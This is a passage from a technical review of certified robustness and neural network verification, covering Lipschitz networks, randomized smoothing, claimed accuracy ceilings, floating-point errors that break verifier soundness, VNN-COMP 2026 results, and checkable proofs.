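This makes much larger networks possible. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to models with a billion parameters and reports the best results on nearly all measures for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The table shows two of the earlier CIFAR-10 results used for comparison in that paper, in per cent.

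| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |

LipNeXt is ahead of both except at 108/255, where AOL's 49.0 per cent is still the highest. When LipNeXt was trained with extra data, making it still larger kept raising its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy.

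These figures look better than the ones for ReLU networks, but they are for very different input sets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all of them change by δ, the ℓ2 distance is √3072·δ, or about 55δ. So an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36/255, but allows all of them to change at once by only about 0.65/255. The corners of the ℓ∞ box with ε = 8/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the center, about 12 times the ball's radius.

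There are also Lipschitz networks for the ℓ∞ distance, such as SortNet in the earlier table. SortNet does better than ReLU networks at 8/255 but considerably worse at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, reports that training these networks on additional images from a generative model has increased their certified accuracy by up to 8 per cent. It also cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set gained about 5 per cent.

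Randomized smoothing works for almost any classifier, but gives a weaker kind of guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If the true probability of that class under the noise is p, with p > ½, the smoothed prediction is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This formula is a theorem, but nobody knows p exactly. One has to estimate it from samples, so the certificate is wrong with some small probability that the user chooses.

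For example, if σ = 0.25 and all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the certified radius is 0.80. With 100,000 copies the radius is 0.95. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses similar sample sizes in tests on two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi. On the Jetson, its method certifies 83.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 75.7 per cent at 3.0. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the changes to all values, and a corner of the 8/255 box is 96 from the centre, so these percentages aren't comparable with those for ReLU networks either. They also apply to the smoothed classifier, which is a different function from the network inside it.

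### Claimed ceilings

Some researchers, including Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), argue that certified accuracy can't rise much further. Zhang and Sun base their argument on the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. This rate is above zero if two classes overlap, so that the same image could belong to either. Requiring robustness increases the overlap because each image's label must also apply to every image within ε of it. From the CIFAR-10 data, Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above about 67.5 per cent at ε = 2/255.

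If two images of different classes are close enough to share a neighbour within ε, no classifier can be both right and robust on both of them. This seems to happen very rarely in CIFAR-10. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest images of different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one value. To share a neighbour, they could differ by at most 2ε in any value, which is 0.016 when ε is 2/255 and 0.063 when ε is 8/255. A classifier could therefore be both right and robust on every image in the dataset. A ceiling of 67.5 per cent has to come from images outside the dataset. Estimating how often those overlap requires assumptions about a distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and 60,000 images are too few to verify those assumptions.

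The results on attacks also count against the estimated limit of 67.5 per cent. De Palma's adversarially trained network withstood AutoAttack on 73.26 per cent of the test images. If the estimate is right, AutoAttack must have missed counterexamples for nearly 6 per cent of the images. That is possible, but the same error would have to affect other networks too, since Melis and colleagues report 72.41 per cent for their teacher network.

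Better verification could refute the ceiling. Kaulen's narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at 2/255, with 658 images undecided. Proving 150 of these robust would raise its certified accuracy to 67.54 per cent, just above the ceiling. But the ceiling applies to the whole distribution, and testing on 10,000 images leaves a sampling error of about one percentage point, so a convincing refutation would require proving about 250 of them robust.

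Extrapolating from adversarial training suggests a different kind of limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the current record for robustness to attacks on CIFAR-10 as 74 per cent, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached using 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They fitted a curve to such results and predict a plateau at about 90 per cent, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to approach. If the plateau held for all networks, it would limit certified accuracy too, but the curve describes only one way of training, and the predicted plateau is far above today's certified results.

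De Palma suggests a narrower limit, that ReLU networks may have "fundamental limitations" at 8/255. Teachers did not significantly improve certified accuracy there, while Lipschitz networks do clearly better. Kaulen's results also suggest a limit. Making the network wider didn't help, and so few images timed out that a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 points. The verifier is therefore no longer the obstacle at this ε. However, the approximation theorems for interval analysis rule out a limit on what ReLU networks of unrestricted size can represent, at least for well-separated images. These experiments have therefore found a limit of present training methods on networks of about this size.

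## When a certificate can be wrong

A running system can violate a well-chosen specification even after a verifier returns "proven". This can happen for three reasons. Most verifiers analyze the network as if it computed with real numbers, but it runs in floating-point arithmetic. The verifier is a large program and may have bugs. The deployed network may also add numbers in a different order, or store them with a different precision, than the verified copy.

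### How the order of addition changes a sign

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ these numbers are 2 apart, so a computer has to round 2²⁴ + 1, and under the standard rule it gets 2²⁴. Suppose the last layer computes the margin of the true class over a wrong one as the sum of 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and −0.5. The exact sum is 0.5, so the true class wins. The computed sum depends on the order and the precision:

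| Order | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴) − 0.5 | 32-bit | −0.5 |
| ((2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1) − 0.5 | 32-bit | 0.5 |
| ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴) − 0.5 | 64-bit | 0.5 |

In the first row, the 1 disappears in the first addition, and the wrong class wins.

Users often don't control the order of additions. Parallel hardware divides a long sum into parts and can combine them in a different order from run to run. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, even counting a + b and b + a as the same.

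Rounding can also break a property that was proved for real numbers, even when the order of operations is fixed. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two 32-bit inputs for which the computed value does decrease. It is 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. Adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up, and this lowers the result by more than the larger numerator raises it.

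These errors are small in ordinary networks. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard bound on the rounding error is (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, in whatever order they are added. The bound is 0.006 for a thousand terms whose absolute values add up to 100, but about 6 for the four terms above, far more than the margin of 0.5.

### Certified inputs that change class

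Jia and Rinard (2020) show in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that some certificates will always have tiny margins. As an image at which a network is robust gradually changes into one that the network puts in a different class, the worst-case margin moves continuously from positive to negative, passing through every small positive value. At some of the images along the way, the property is true for real numbers, but by less than the rounding error.

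To find images that were certified robust but had misclassified inputs nearby, Jia and Rinard darkened natural images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove them robust. They then took the point in each image's neighbourhood that was closest to being misclassified and searched around it for an input that the actual program misclassified. They found examples for each of five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, on CPUs and GPUs. They had to search separately for each one because the implementations round differently.

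Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, did not need to alter the images or build special networks. They attacked certified radii, the distances within which a classifier's prediction is supposed to stay constant. For a linear classifier that computes w·x + b, the exact radius in the ℓ2 distance is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If a computer rounds up the distance from an input to the decision boundary, some points inside the certified radius lie across that boundary. An attack that searches for such points succeeded on more than 50 per cent of inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23 per cent for a linear classifier of MNIST digits, and up to 15 per cent for a neural network with radii from β-CROWN.

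These rates come from a setting in which the distance between the two inputs is also computed in floating-point arithmetic, so some successful inputs may lie slightly outside the radius. When Jin and colleagues required an upper bound on the true distance to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a sound repair in general, because the error grows with the number of input features and operations. In their experiments the errors ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some attacks still worked with the radius reduced by 0.1.

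The most serious results concern networks designed by an attacker. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. This is possible because the sign of a sum like the four-term one above can differ between environments, and later layers can react to the sign. A verifier can correctly prove such a network robust in exact arithmetic, where it behaves well on all inputs, yet the network can give the wrong class for most inputs in the environment the attacker has chosen. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable.

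Rounding errors matter most when someone relies on a certificate to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. If a user has trained the network and nobody has tampered with it, rounding should mainly affect inputs whose proven margin is close to zero.

### Outward rounding and its limit

The usual defence is outward rounding. When interval analysis computes a bound that the computer can't represent, it rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up. In the first order in the table, the sum of 2²⁴ and 1 gets the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2]. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2], and subtracting 0.5 gives [−0.5, 1.5]. This final interval contains both the exact result and the wrong one, so the verifier correctly does not certify the margin.

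In the second order, every step is exact and the interval is [0.5, 0.5], so a verifier that adds in this order proves that the margin is positive. The exact sum is positive, but a network that adds in the first order returns −0.5. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact result, from practical soundness, which concerns every result the deployed program can return. Interval analysis with outward rounding is theoretically sound in any order, but to bound the floating-point result as well, it must be given the order that produces the extreme values. The theorem about exact interval bounds for floating-point networks avoids this problem by fixing the order. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order varies at random, although some developers claim otherwise.

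A verifier could instead require the margin to exceed an error bound that holds for every order of summation, such as the one given above. This would reject the four-term sum and still accept most ordinary margins. But the bound applies to plain sums, and fast convolution algorithms such as Winograd's combine the numbers differently. Jia and Rinard mention tools that already account for rounding in direct sums, but they leave open how well this would work for Winograd convolutions.

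In integer arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect the sum unless a result becomes too large to store. Jia and Rinard mention networks that use integer or fixed-point numbers as an alternative, as do Szász and colleagues.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail to determine every rounding step. C code specifies much more of this detail, and general software verifiers can analyze its floating-point operations.

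Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, an incorrect one on 3 per cent and none on the other 86 per cent. About a fifth of all verdicts were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some programs call mathematical functions such as tanh, whose exact behaviour depends on the library. Giving the tools the code for these functions made little difference.

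This approach checks the deployed code, which is the right thing to check, but its tools are not yet a usable replacement for network verifiers. They have also made more mistakes than the better network verifiers.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives some evidence of how often network verifiers are wrong. Ladner and colleagues count the incorrect answers in its 2026 regular track, including reports of a violation without a valid counterexample.

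| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in safeNLP, the rest in 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in dist-shift, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (image generation) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
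| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 | |

These counts don't separate false proofs from failed counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because they are easy to detect. Agate's developer, for example, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

A false proof is harder to detect. The organisers penalise it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool without penalties may still have made false claims. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of them as proven properties and gave SobolBox only two penalties.

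The same problem affects ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers. Eight of the 72 properties in the dist-shift benchmark are false. ACT settled one of those eight correctly and received penalties on the other seven.

Two benchmarks test soundness directly. One of them, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, much like the network in the first section. The designer knows which half of the formulas are satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright settled all 100 correctly. CORA settled 99 and received a penalty on the last. Ladner and colleagues say they will consider using known answers like these as the ground truth in future competitions.

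SoundnessBench contains 60 properties, some with counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. SuperSimple, which relies on one standard attack, found none of these counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. A verifier with a bug that produces false proofs is more likely to be penalized here than on a benchmark where nobody can find the counterexamples.

### Checking a counterexample

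Even a counterexample can be disputed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the file's constraints by no more than a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. But this tolerance changes the problem. Suppose a network returns its input, f(x) = x, with x between 0 and 1, and a counterexample is any x with f(x) ≥ 1.00005. No such x exists, and a verifier can prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, x = 1 counts as a counterexample because f(1) = 1 is within the tolerance of 1.00005. Both answers could then count as correct, since the proof holds for the original problem and the counterexample holds for the relaxed one.

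Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output also satisfies the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool's claim of a proof. If the output misses a condition by at most 0.0001, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate class that still earns full points but can't be used to penalise another tool.

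In the example, x = 1 falls into this separate class, so both tools still get their points. The rule prevents a correct proof from losing points, but it doesn't always determine which tool's result is correct. An input such as x = 1.00005, which earlier rules might have accepted, is now invalid. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also a floating-point computation, so the verdict on a counterexample very close to the boundary may depend on the software and the processor.

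### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can output its proof for a separate program to check. One version of Marabou, which combines case splits with linear programming, does this. Its proof is a tree in which each branching point splits on the state of one ReLU, and each leaf lists multipliers that show that the linear constraints in that case contradict each other.

The max network from the earlier sections gives a short example. It computes y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the specification is y < 1.2. A counterexample would have to satisfy y ≥ 1.2 and these three equations:

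1. y − x₂ − r = 0
2. r − v − a = 0
3. v − x₁ + x₂ = 0

Here v and r are the ReLU's input and output, and a is the difference between them, which is never negative. If the ReLU is inactive, v ≤ 0 and r = 0. If it is active, v ≥ 0 and a = 0. The proof has one split and two leaves:

| ReLU | Multipliers | Resulting equation | Smallest value of its left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | 1, 0, 0 | y − x₂ − r = 0 | 1.2 − 1 − 0 = 0.2 |
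| active | 1, 1, 1 | y − x₁ − a = 0 | 1.2 − 1 − 0 = 0.2 |

In both cases the left side would have to be 0 but is at least 0.2, so no counterexample exists. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints are contradictory.

The checker first confirms that the two branches of every split cover both states of the same ReLU. At each leaf, it multiplies the equations by the given multipliers, adds them up, and inserts the bounds. This requires no search or linear programming, and it doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If rounding turned the second 1 in the active case into 0.999, the smallest value would be 0.199, which is still a contradiction.

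Real proofs also contain lemmas. For example, if r = ReLU(v), r ≤ 5 and v ≤ 7, a verifier can tighten the upper bound on v from 7 to 5. This step uses the ReLU, so multipliers for the linear equations alone can't justify it, and the proof must record it separately. Verifiers derive many such bounds and never use most of them.

Proofs can be very large. Each leaf of the proof tree needs one multiplier per equation. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has about 600 equations, so each leaf takes roughly 5 kilobytes. A proof with 1,241 leaves, the average for the head-on property in the original experiments, would take about 6 megabytes without lemmas, and one with a billion leaves would take 5 terabytes. Producing proofs also slows the verifier, because some of its optimisations don't support them and have to be switched off.

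Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) describe a way to remove unused lemmas from proofs in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Once the verifier has closed a leaf, their method traces the contradiction back to the bounds it depends on, then to the lemmas that produced those bounds, and so on to the start. It deletes lemmas that no leaf needs, and a second step looks for contradictions that depend on fewer lemmas. Neither step changes the number of leaves. Their best version made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

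*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network instead. For example, if two neurons both have values between 0.4 and 0.5, and a neuron in the next layer adds them with weights 1 and 2, the smaller network drops both neurons and replaces their contribution with the interval [1.2, 1.5]. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network's possible outputs include those of the original. If the smaller network is too imprecise, the method restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues call this work in progress and have not yet evaluated the method or measured any savings.

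VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

### What users still have to trust

With a checked proof, users no longer have to trust the verifier or its linear programming solver. They still have to trust the checker, but it is a much simpler program and can avoid rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions.

Users of a certificate also have to trust the translation of the network and the specification into equations. If the translation omits a bias or reverses a constraint, the checker may accept a valid proof about a different network or property.

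The equations still describe real numbers. For the four-term sum at the start of this section, a checker that uses exact fractions would correctly accept a proof that the margin is positive, even though the deployed network could return −0.5.
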